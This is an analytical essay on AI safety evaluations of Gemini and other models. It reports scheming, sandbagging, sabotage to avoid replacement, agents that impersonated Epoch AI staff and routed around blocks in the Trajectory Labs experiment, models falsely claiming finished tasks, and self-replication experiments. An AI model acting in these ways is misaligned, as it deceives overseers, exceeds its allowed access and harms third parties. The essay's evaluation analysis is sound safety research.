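On Optimize LLM Foundry, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a fine-tuning program from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution takes 94. Google DeepMind described this as double the human score. Applying RE-Bench's normalization to the running times gives about 1.2 times the human score, and applying it to their logarithms gives about 1.6 times, so "double" probably refers to speed. The agent was far better than the expert at speeding up model training, a skill that a self-improving agent would need.

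The average of 1.27 was still below the alert threshold, though Google no longer described it as "substantially" below. The score also weakens Google's argument about the lower research CCL, because 1.27 is low only compared with the unpublished threshold.

The change in situational awareness matters more for self-proliferation. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently. In one, "max tokens", a configuration file severely limits how much the agent can write at a time, and the agent must notice the limit and edit the file to finish its task. An agent on a rented server would need the same kind of skill to repair itself. Google found the model's performance on the other challenges too inconsistent to reach the alert threshold.

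A safety case like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now have to rely less on poor situational awareness and more on weak stealth. Google treats the gap between an alert threshold and its CCL as a "safety buffer" that lasts until the next regular test. Success on those three challenges became almost certain within three months, which suggests the buffer needs to be wide, although Deep Think mode may explain some of the gain.

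In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz was glad that Google had run the tests and thought a brief summary much better than nothing. But he called the lack of detail a poor precedent and "rather unacceptable" for a model that might be among the world's most capable. He was slightly wrong to write that the model had reached several alert thresholds, since Google listed only the one for hacking. His main complaint is fair, because although the card gives a few precise figures, readers cannot work out how many of the 11 situational-awareness challenges the model solved, or whether it still solved the three that 3 Pro had.

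Google had drawn a similar complaint shortly before, when it released an upgraded Deep Think without any safety results. According to Mowshowitz, Google said that the Frontier Safety Framework did not require new tests for the upgrade, but that it had run some anyway and would soon share the results. He found both the argument and the delay unacceptable. For the original Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had reported only that the results were consistent with the first assessment. Google published even less evidence for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which it cleared based on 3 Pro's results because Flash was less capable.

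Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics of the Deep Think release were missing the real problem, which is that anyone willing to pay for more computing can build a system that outperforms the product a developer tested. He proposed that testers measure what a model could do with a good scaffold and, say, $1,000 of computing. This would suit tests of self-proliferation well, because a profitable agent could spend its surplus on longer reasoning and more attempts. Extra computing is not always worth the cost, though. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was considerably worse at hacking with Deep Think than without it after accounting for cost.

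### Test awareness and deliberate underperformance

Test awareness, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's recognition that its task is part of a test. A model with this awareness can sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming so that testers do not flag it as dangerous. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains that if developers underestimate a model's abilities, they may release it with too few safeguards. A bad actor could also train a model to sandbag.

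This possibility matters for Gemini because Google's verdicts on stealth and situational awareness rest on the models' failures. Fifty straight failures imply an upper limit of about 6% on the agent's ability to succeed only if it was trying. If an agent could succeed half the time but held back in 49 of every 50 runs, its measured success rate would be 1%, and it would fail all 50 attempts about 60% of the time. More attempts can reduce the role of luck, but they cannot reveal the ability of an agent that holds back every time.

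Google ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk domain, and people also read some of the transcripts from the research and misalignment tests. These readers found clear signs that Gemini 3 Pro recognized artificial settings, but no example of sandbagging. In one stealth challenge, the model noticed that an email it had just sent had a timestamp later than the current time. It attributed this to a possible "simulation artifact" and continued without mentioning it. In another, it considered whether the reviewer checking its work was a language model that it could manipulate.

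The word "sandbag" does appear in one transcript. The model had already triggered two warnings for suspicious output, and more would end the run. To avoid that, it considered giving up its secret goal and completing only its ordinary tasks, but decided to continue with the secret goal. Google was right not to count this as an attempt to mislead the testers about the model's abilities, since the plan was to avoid being stopped within the scenario, but the model did consider holding back as a tactic.

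Google's search for sandbagging relies heavily on the model's chain of thought, so it would miss a model that underperforms without writing down why. Google found that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. It also argued that training gave the model little incentive to disguise its reasoning, because nearly all rewards ignored its content. These are good reasons to take the negative finding seriously, but Google did not report trying its checks on a model known to sandbag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes such a test, in which one team trained five models, some to underperform and others as decoys, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging.

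Test awareness may begin during training. Google found at least one example in a brief look at training transcripts, and noted that awareness of oversight during training may make sandbagging more likely. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warned that developers have no clear way to address test awareness without risking hiding it instead of reducing it.

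Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87, which means the newer model misranked about half as many pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89.

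Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a direct question makes a test easier to recognize. The scores also depend partly on which models wrote the transcripts of real use. Even so, the increase makes the "not reached" verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro somewhat weaker evidence than the same verdict on 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish test-awareness scores alongside safety results, but Google did not include them in the 3.1 Pro card.

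Gemini 3 also suspects it is being tested when it isn't. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case in which Gemini 3 Pro was asked to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. In its reasoning, the model treated the newsletter as fiction because the date, November 2025, seemed to lie in the future, probably because its training data ended in January 2025. If a model mistakes much of its real work for a test, any habit of holding back in tests would also affect that work, so the test results would be less misleading. The article also reports that the model could recite a string that benchmark creators put in their files so that developers can exclude them from training. This suggests that Google trained the model on benchmark data, though not necessarily on Google's own safety tests.

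When a test measures what a model is inclined to do, the model's awareness of being tested can distort the results in either direction. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines transcripts from three sets of scenarios. In one, the model has 15 tries to guess a number between 1 and 1,024, and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. The instructions forbid cheating, but the answer is in a file that the model can open. Gemini often looked at the answer or got around the puzzle in another way, even when the instructions allowed it to give up.

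The model acted unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described a scenario as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described a puzzle or a simulation. The team did not show that these beliefs caused the behavior, but it concluded that such tests often provide neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often a model would misbehave in real use. This is a problem for version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which lets Google accept a risk on the grounds that a model is very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations.

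One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on two Google DeepMind studies, compares two approaches. In the first study, Gemini models worked as agents in a workplace simulated by a language model, and the agents misbehaved in about 2–3% of scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the agent. It sabotaged the work in 6.2% of runs, but in only 0.2% after the researchers removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights. Such self-preservation might lead an agent to copy itself, but the researchers attributed much of the misbehavior in the study to role-playing and to pursuing goals too eagerly.

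The second study used real code from Google's own safety research, with tasks that gave the agent a chance to weaken the monitoring of models like itself. The models seldom suspected a test, and none schemed unless the researchers added prompts to encourage it. Without a hidden goal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro schemed, and only with two of the ten prompts that encouraged it to act more independently. The realistic setting makes this better evidence about the models' inclinations than the simulated scenarios. The study is less reassuring about misuse, because when the researchers wrote a hidden goal into the prompt, they could get Gemini 3.1 Pro to scheme in every one of these tests.

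## Gemini 4: the 2026 assessment of loss of control

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on October 13, 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called it the company's latest frontier model, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety the same day. Google dated the full safety report October 2026, whereas the full technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came three months after that model.

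### A chapter on loss of control

The Gemini 3 Pro safety report covered only the Frontier Safety Framework, and in it Google still called its approach to misalignment exploratory. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers the model's training, the safeguards that operate while people use it, and AI control, which means monitoring an AI system and blocking harmful actions in case it is working against its developer. Loss of control now has its own four-part chapter of at least 30 pages.

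| Part of the chapter | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| CCL and TCL assessments | 63–73 | Threat models, assessment against each type of threshold, conclusions |
| Overall assessment of AI research risks | 74–78 | Threat model and two findings |
| Overall assessment of loss-of-control risks | 79–89 | Main findings, scope, details, key assumptions |
| Alignment assessment | From 90 | Includes cheating and overreach |

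In the first part, Google spends about four pages on the TCL and two on the research CCLs, although a CCL marks the more severe harm. The report has a general section on independent external testing near the start, and each of the three misuse domains has its own, but the threshold part of the loss-of-control chapter has none. External results would be especially useful here because external testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was inclined to deceive in certain circumstances.

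### Automation of AI research

Google's first finding on research is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. The second is that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. These findings are compatible because the parts that people still do limit the overall pace. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

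1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 30% of the work ten times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.4. Making that 30% instantaneous would barely increase the factor. To double the pace, which was Google's example for the lower research CCL in version 2.0 of the framework, AI would have to make half of the work instantaneous or greatly speed up a larger share. The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they might respond to automation by running many more experiments.

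A finding about the actual pace of research is more direct evidence than the RE-Bench scores that Google had mainly relied on for earlier models. But an acceleration becomes visible only after researchers have used a model for some time, so a benchmark can give an earlier warning.

The second finding matters more for self-proliferation, because an agent can improve itself without speeding up the whole field. It might only need to fine-tune a model or make its own software cheaper to run, and AI could automate these kinds of tasks first. However, an agent on a rented server would have no human colleagues to do the work that still needs people, which would limit what it could achieve.

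### Whether Argon reached the stealth threshold

The layout of Argon's safety report suggests, but does not prove, that the model reached the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. At this level, Google can no longer rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards, and it must assess the model's remaining misalignment risk. The report contains an 11-page assessment of loss-of-control risk, an alignment assessment and a section on AI control, which together would meet that requirement.

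Google could also have done this work for a model just below the threshold. That would have been sensible, given Gemini 3.1 Pro's progress in situational awareness.

The scores on individual challenges matter because Google's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the model's failures. The researchers who designed the challenges expected a model to pass most of the stealth set and most of the situational-awareness set before it became capable of scheming. If Argon outperformed people on every stealth challenge but still failed most of the situational-awareness ones, Google could still make a weaker version of that argument. If it passed most of both sets, Google would need a different argument.

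Version 3.1 of the framework allows two safety arguments, one based on Google's safeguards and one on the model's inclinations. Both are harder to establish than a model's failure on a test. The first requires evidence that monitors would catch a model that is trying to avoid them, and the second depends on tests that a model may recognize as tests. Google gave evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance a separate heading in the CBRN part of the report. The problem matters at least as much in the TCL assessment, and Google may discuss it there, but the threshold part of the loss-of-control chapter has no separate heading for it.

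It is also unclear whether Google tested replication. No heading in the parts on thresholds, AI research and overall risk mentions replication, self-proliferation or a model copying out its own weights. Google could still have included any of these among its threat models or in the details of the overall assessment. Exfiltration would fit best there. A test of whether Argon could earn money and keep a copy running is less likely, since Google no longer has a threshold for that ability.

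The position of Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released in November 2026, is even less clear. If Google follows its practice for the Gemini 3 family, the Argon report will also have to cover Carbon. That would be reasonable if Carbon is less capable than Argon, but harder to justify if it is more capable.

### The Trajectory Labs experiment

Some evidence about Argon's inclinations came from outside Google. In October 2026, the AI safety research company Trajectory Labs told a group of agents to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the nonprofit research group Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs left on the safeguards in Google's API, the interface developers use to access the model. The instructions included repeated orders never to give up or stop, according to *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish news article from Geekweek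 Interia.

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控*, 2026), about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords and records of benchmark tests. Epoch AI noticed the unusual activity and set up an "agent hotline" through which the agents could write to its staff. Over the next three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to an interface that the researchers had prepared, or about five requests a minute per agent. In some messages they impersonated real Epoch AI employees, and in others they falsely claimed to be engineers who needed information about the benchmark.

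Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI about the attacks the next morning, and the two organizations agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. Some agents detected that they were working on a copy, found the real site and reconnected to it. When the researchers blocked that route, the agents found another. After a further restriction, one agent reached the site's content through an outside service. The agents also improvised a message board and used it to share ways around the restrictions.

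Epoch AI's incident report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, counts three events in October and states that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on November 2. Geekweek Interia reports that Epoch AI did not independently verify which models took part, so the identification of the agents as Argon depends on Trajectory Labs.

### What the agents were inclined to do

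The testers asked for answers, and the agents resorted on their own to attempted break-ins and impersonation. This is evidence of a bad inclination, but not of scheming, because the agents were using unauthorized means to pursue a goal that a person had given them. Google's alignment assessment covers this type of behavior in its section on specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task by unintended means), cheating and overreach.

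The setup also put strong pressure on the agents, because they could not complete the task honestly and the instructions ruled out the correct response, which was to report that the problems did not exist. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how often Argon would behave this way in ordinary use. Testers could measure how much the instructions contributed by giving the same task to agents that are free to stop. Google's own study of realistic coding tasks suggests the contribution could be large, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, when it had no hidden goal, schemed only if prompts encouraged it to act more independently.

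Still, the conditions were plausible. People give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and an impatient user might well add an instruction never to give up. Google's API safeguards also failed to prevent the behavior. One probable reason is that a request for benchmark answers looks harmless, so a filter for dangerous requests would have little to block until the agents had started working.

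Some of the misbehavior in Google DeepMind's simulated workplace may have been role-playing by agents that thought everything was a simulation. Role-playing is a poor explanation for the agents that recognized the copy of Epoch AI's website, because they left the artificial setting to look for the real one. Eagerness to complete the task fits their behavior better.

If Google argues that Argon is very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations, it will have to account for these results. It could reasonably reply that overreach is easier to detect than scheming, because an agent that isn't trying to hide leaves plenty of evidence. But an overeager agent can still do real damage, and it might copy itself to another machine just to finish its task.

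### Persistence without self-sufficiency

The experiment also provides some evidence of ability. Unlike the METR agents that got stuck in loops in 2023, these agents changed their approach each time the researchers blocked them. Some also worked out that a website was a copy, a form of situational awareness that the test was not designed to measure.

The agents' stealth was much less impressive. Epoch AI on its own noticed the activity, and the agents then sent hundreds of messages through a channel that its staff were watching. But this is only weak evidence that Argon lacks stealth, because the agents may have had no reason to avoid attention.

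None of this required the agents to support themselves by earning money, renting a server or obtaining Gemini's weights. They depended on Google's API throughout, so either Trajectory Labs or Google could have stopped them by ending their access. Their persistence might even have been a handicap if they had been paying for their own computing, because an agent that spends hours looking for answers that don't exist wastes money. To sustain itself, an agent has to recognize and abandon hopeless projects, but these agents had orders not to give up.

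The message board result may be the most relevant to self-proliferation, because the threat model involves many agents working together. On the researchers' deliberately vulnerable local copy of the website, one agent posted a way past a security measure, and another used it to get login details and open a page. To see how much such sharing could help, suppose 40 agents face three barriers in a row, and each gets one attempt at each barrier with a 5% chance of success.

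| | Chance that at least one agent passes all three barriers |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.01% |
| 40 agents that share nothing | 0.5% |
| 40 agents that share every solution | 66% |

Without sharing, a single agent has to pass all three barriers itself, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. With sharing, all 40 agents can move past a barrier once any one of them succeeds. The chance of at least one success among 40 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, so the chance that the group passes all three barriers is 0.87³, or about 66%.

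The real benefit is probably smaller, because attempts by agents running on the same model are not fully independent. But the 2024 self-proliferation tests scored agents individually, so even new scores on all ten tasks could understate what a cooperating group can do.

The Trajectory Labs experiment also shows how difficult it would be to repeat those tasks safely, since several of them need the live internet. Its agents together made about 200 requests a minute, far too many for a person to approve one by one, which the public version of the 2024 tests requires by default. Moving the agents to a copy of the website did not solve the problem, because they could still reach the original.

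## Forecasts and outside measurements of the pace

For its March 2024 study, Google hired eight superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to estimate when AI systems would pass the study's tests. Some of those dates are now in the past. Researchers outside Google have also begun to measure replication.

### What the forecasters expected

Listwan reports that forecasters put the chance of AI systems completing half of the self-proliferation tasks above 50% by the end of 2025 and above 75% by the end of 2026. They expected the remaining tasks to follow between 2026 and 2029. No Gemini agent had completed any of the ten tasks at the time, so the forecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would go from zero to five in under two years.

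These percentages come from one pooled forecast, which combines the eight people's answers into a single distribution of dates. The median is the date by which success has a 50% chance in that forecast, and the 75th percentile is the date by which it has a 75% chance. Listwan treats the percentages as shares of experts, as if more than half had predicted success by 2025, but an average probability doesn't show how many forecasters expected success. If all eight gave a 50% chance, the average would be 50% although nobody had predicted success. It would also be 50% if the panel were sharply divided, with four giving 90% and four giving 10%.

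The implications of a pooled forecast also change as time passes. Suppose the chance of success were exactly 50% by the end of 2025 and 75% by the end of 2026. If no system had succeeded by the end of 2025, the chance of success during 2026 would be 50%, because half of the remaining probability falls in that year. A failure to succeed by the end of 2026 would not refute the forecast either, since a well-judged 75% forecast fails one time in four.

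Phuong mentioned a related exercise in *Dangerous Capability Evals*. In late 2023, superforecasters estimated when frontier models would reach certain Critical Capability Levels, and they expected models to reach some of them in 2025 or 2027. She said the forecasters generally agreed that the timelines were short, which suggests less division than in the four-against-four example.

### Whether Gemini results can settle the forecasts

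No published Gemini result can answer the question about self-proliferation. The latest published scores are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which completed none of the ten tasks in 2024, well before the median forecast date. A later Gemini model may or may not have completed five by the end of 2025. The question was about AI systems in general, so another developer's model could also answer it. An agent that completed five whole tasks in the public version would be good evidence for a yes, while a failure would be weaker evidence for a no, because a different model or better scaffolding might succeed.

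The hacking forecast is easier to check. According to Listwan, the forecasters gave a better than even chance that an AI system would solve all of Google DeepMind's hacking challenges by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved all 13 challenges in its in-house set. If the question referred to that set, the forecasters were right to expect success so soon. One correct forecast is weak evidence about their judgement, and hacking challenges suit an AI agent better than opening accounts or selling a product. Still, a correct forecast gives some reason to take their dates for self-proliferation seriously.

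The forecasts about CCLs are harder to judge. Google concluded that no Gemini model up to 3.1 Pro had reached one, but Phuong did not say which levels the forecasters expected in 2025, and the forecasters' question also covered other developers' models. If they made a forecast for Google's replication threshold, it can't be checked against Google's later conclusions, because the company removed that threshold in February 2025.

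### RepliBench

The closest outside counterpart to Google's ten tasks is *RepliBench*, which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, introduced in 2025. It adapts fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The institute started with an AI system replicating across the internet and broke down what that would require until each piece was small enough to test. This produced four main capabilities and 20 evaluations. The institute gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in its main text and 86 in a caption.

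| Capability | Example of a task | How the models did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights from a protected server | Struggled against more realistic defenses |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, or pass an identity check with a fabricated ID | Good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check completely |
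| Replicating onto computers | Deploy a copy that can deploy another copy | Struggled |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments |

The first row covers escape, which none of Google's ten tasks tested. RepliBench also simulates outside services such as payment processors where it can. This avoids running agents on the live internet, but a simulated bank or cloud provider is probably easier to fool than a real one.

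The institute tested seven leading models. The best had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. Allowing ten attempts makes full replication seem closer than it is. An agent with a 6.7% chance per attempt at each of the four capabilities would have even odds of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at any one of them. If the capabilities were independent, its chance of succeeding at all four would be 1 in 16 with ten attempts at each, but about 1 in 50,000 with one attempt at each. Ten attempts may be realistic for filling in a sign-up form, but an agent may get only one attempt to copy its weights out of a laboratory.

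The institute concludes from its design that a model that cannot perform all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but that success on all of them would not guarantee that it could. The first claim depends on which route to replication the institute had in mind. For example, an agent that breaks into other people's computers does not need to pass the identity check that renting computers may require.

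Some failures may also have reflected reluctance more than inability. The institute's researchers saw models claim to have finished a task without taking any action, refuse after noticing that the setting was simulated, and skip subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. Failures at the identity check are less likely to last, because models often tried to draw an ID card with simple graphics code, and the institute expected newer image generators to improve the results substantially.

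### The British trend figures

The AI Security Institute later used 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations to measure progress over time. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the report to December 18, 2025, so the figures predate all 2026 models.

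The improvement was uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were strongest at the early stages, getting money and computing power. They still struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep their access, as in the first round of tests. The institute therefore judged models unlikely to self-replicate successfully in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

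The institute's hacking results support this judgement. In one test, the agent must work through a network of computers in nine stages. Models increasingly managed the easiest of the first three stages, but their success rates on the other two remained low. By contrast, the best models completed individual apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time.

Better scaffolding might raise all these scores. Two weeks of work on one agent's tools and instructions added nearly 10 percentage points to its results on a set of hacking tasks. The AI Security Institute warns that its scores may underestimate what models can do, but also that readers should not treat its trends as forecasts. The institute adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to unprompted.

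It is unclear how Gemini did on RepliBench. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best results. The institute's own summary of RepliBench does not name the seven models, and its trends report keeps the models anonymous. Google had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro by summer 2025, so that model may have earned one of the best scores in the trends report, but nothing in the report confirms it.

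### Direct tests of replication

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence instead of its parts. They told agents to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working AI model there, and counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Earlier work had skipped the break-in. In 2025, for example, Pan and colleagues gave an agent direct access to the target machine, and it replicated itself in 70% of attempts.

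The May 2026 results cover three generations of models from two developers. They leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

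Refusals greatly lower the success rates of some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all runs.

The Claude results show that a model can be reliable at one component skill well before it can reliably complete the whole task. Opus 4 gained full control of the target server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. It mostly failed at moving the weights and getting the copied model to run. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 broke in about as reliably, and most of its runs ended in a working copy. A test of hacking alone would have shown almost no progress between the two models.

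The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen, a family of freely downloadable Chinese models. Qwen models also acted as agents and copied themselves. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, produced a working copy in 33% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.4. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, with each new copy attacking the next target. The four machines were on three continents, and the chain ran for 2 hours 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

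Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were easy. Each server had a single simple weakness, none of the defenses a company would normally use, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The agents also received the target's address. Outside the test, they would have to find vulnerable servers with graphics processors powerful enough to run the model, and Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle.

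Anthropic tested smaller models on cheaper machines in October 2026. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reported that it reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. When small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

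Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They expect that small replicating models may be possible soon after. A Reuters story on the website KSL, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, merged the two predictions and gave the end of the year as the date when small models would be able to replicate by themselves.

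Google's technology played a minor part in this study, in which the researchers ran a version of Gemma 4, one of Google's downloadable models, on 15 linked TV boxes to check that such hardware could host a model at all. The boxes cost about $55 each. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the model produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent that writes 1,000 tokens per step would take about 43 minutes per step. The researchers were testing the hardware, so the result is not evidence about Gemma's ability to replicate.

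Air and colleagues did not test any Gemini model, and their results for other models are not a safe basis for guessing a Gemini score. Leading models of about the same age can evidently differ a great deal at this task. GPT-5.4 came out only a month after Claude Opus 4.6 but succeeded less than half as often. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same month as Opus 4.6, but that doesn't show the two would score similarly.

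### Fast components, slower survival

Judgements of the pace already differed in 2024, when Phuong called the rise in Gemini's scores steep and Mowshowitz saw nothing scary in Gemini 1.5. Air and colleagues now make the strongest claim for rapid progress, writing that self-replication is "no longer hypothetical". Their best evidence is the rise from 6% to 81% within a year, which they measured by running successive models through the same test. Google gave up this kind of direct comparison in its hacking tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Air and colleagues also argue that defenders may be too slow, since a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make and companies typically need ten days to detect an intruder.

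That comparison is a fair warning about detection, but it is not a good way to estimate how far an agent would spread. If the number of copies doubled every hour, there would be about a billion after 30 hours, but the agent would run out of suitable, vulnerable servers long before then. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double only every few days. It might still spread further, because such devices are much more numerous and often poorly secured.

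Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, rejects Anthropic's warning. Nolan quotes him objecting that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the researchers told the agents to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He calls the experiment "engineered to succeed" and says it still did not demonstrate what the headline suggested. His point about the missing login is the strongest, because getting in is a large part of a real worm's task. According to Saxton, Anthropic's researchers accept this point and call their results an upper bound. They also write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Kurtzer's objection to the instruction to spread is weaker, because the study was about what the models can do, and a criminal could give the same instruction.

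Other researchers have found obstacles after the first copy. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) count self-replication as complete only if it persists and works across different computing environments. They tested both downloadable and proprietary models and found "significant obstacles", including trouble with context retention and multi-agent decision-making. Air and colleagues also saw some decline. One Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first machine, and its copies succeeded in 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets differed, so the copies were not necessarily weaker than the original.

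Scores on the AI Security Institute's RepliBench rose quickly while the institute still considered real-world success unlikely, and the two views are compatible. The newer tests have weakened part of the case for a long delay. A model that uses hacked computers doesn't need to pass identity checks or make payments, which were among the clearest barriers in RepliBench, and models can now do the copying that earlier ones found hard. Defenders remain the main untested obstacle. Air and colleagues left out normal defenses, and neither their experiment nor Anthropic's required a copy to survive for weeks while a server's owner tried to remove it. Models' ability to achieve complete survival therefore probably lags well behind their component skills, but the jump between Claude Opus 4 and 4.6 is a reason not to assume the lag will last for years.

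The ability to replicate also does not determine when an incident would happen, because someone has to direct an agent to replicate or the agent has to start by itself. By late 2025, the institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. However, according to Air and colleagues, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of agents in realistic working environments, found that more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they came under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. Even models with identical success rates at replication could therefore pose very different risks.

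As these scores rose, developers gave replication less weight in their rules. Google removed its replication threshold in 2025, and OpenAI gave the ability lower priority. Air and colleagues add that Anthropic once used autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026.
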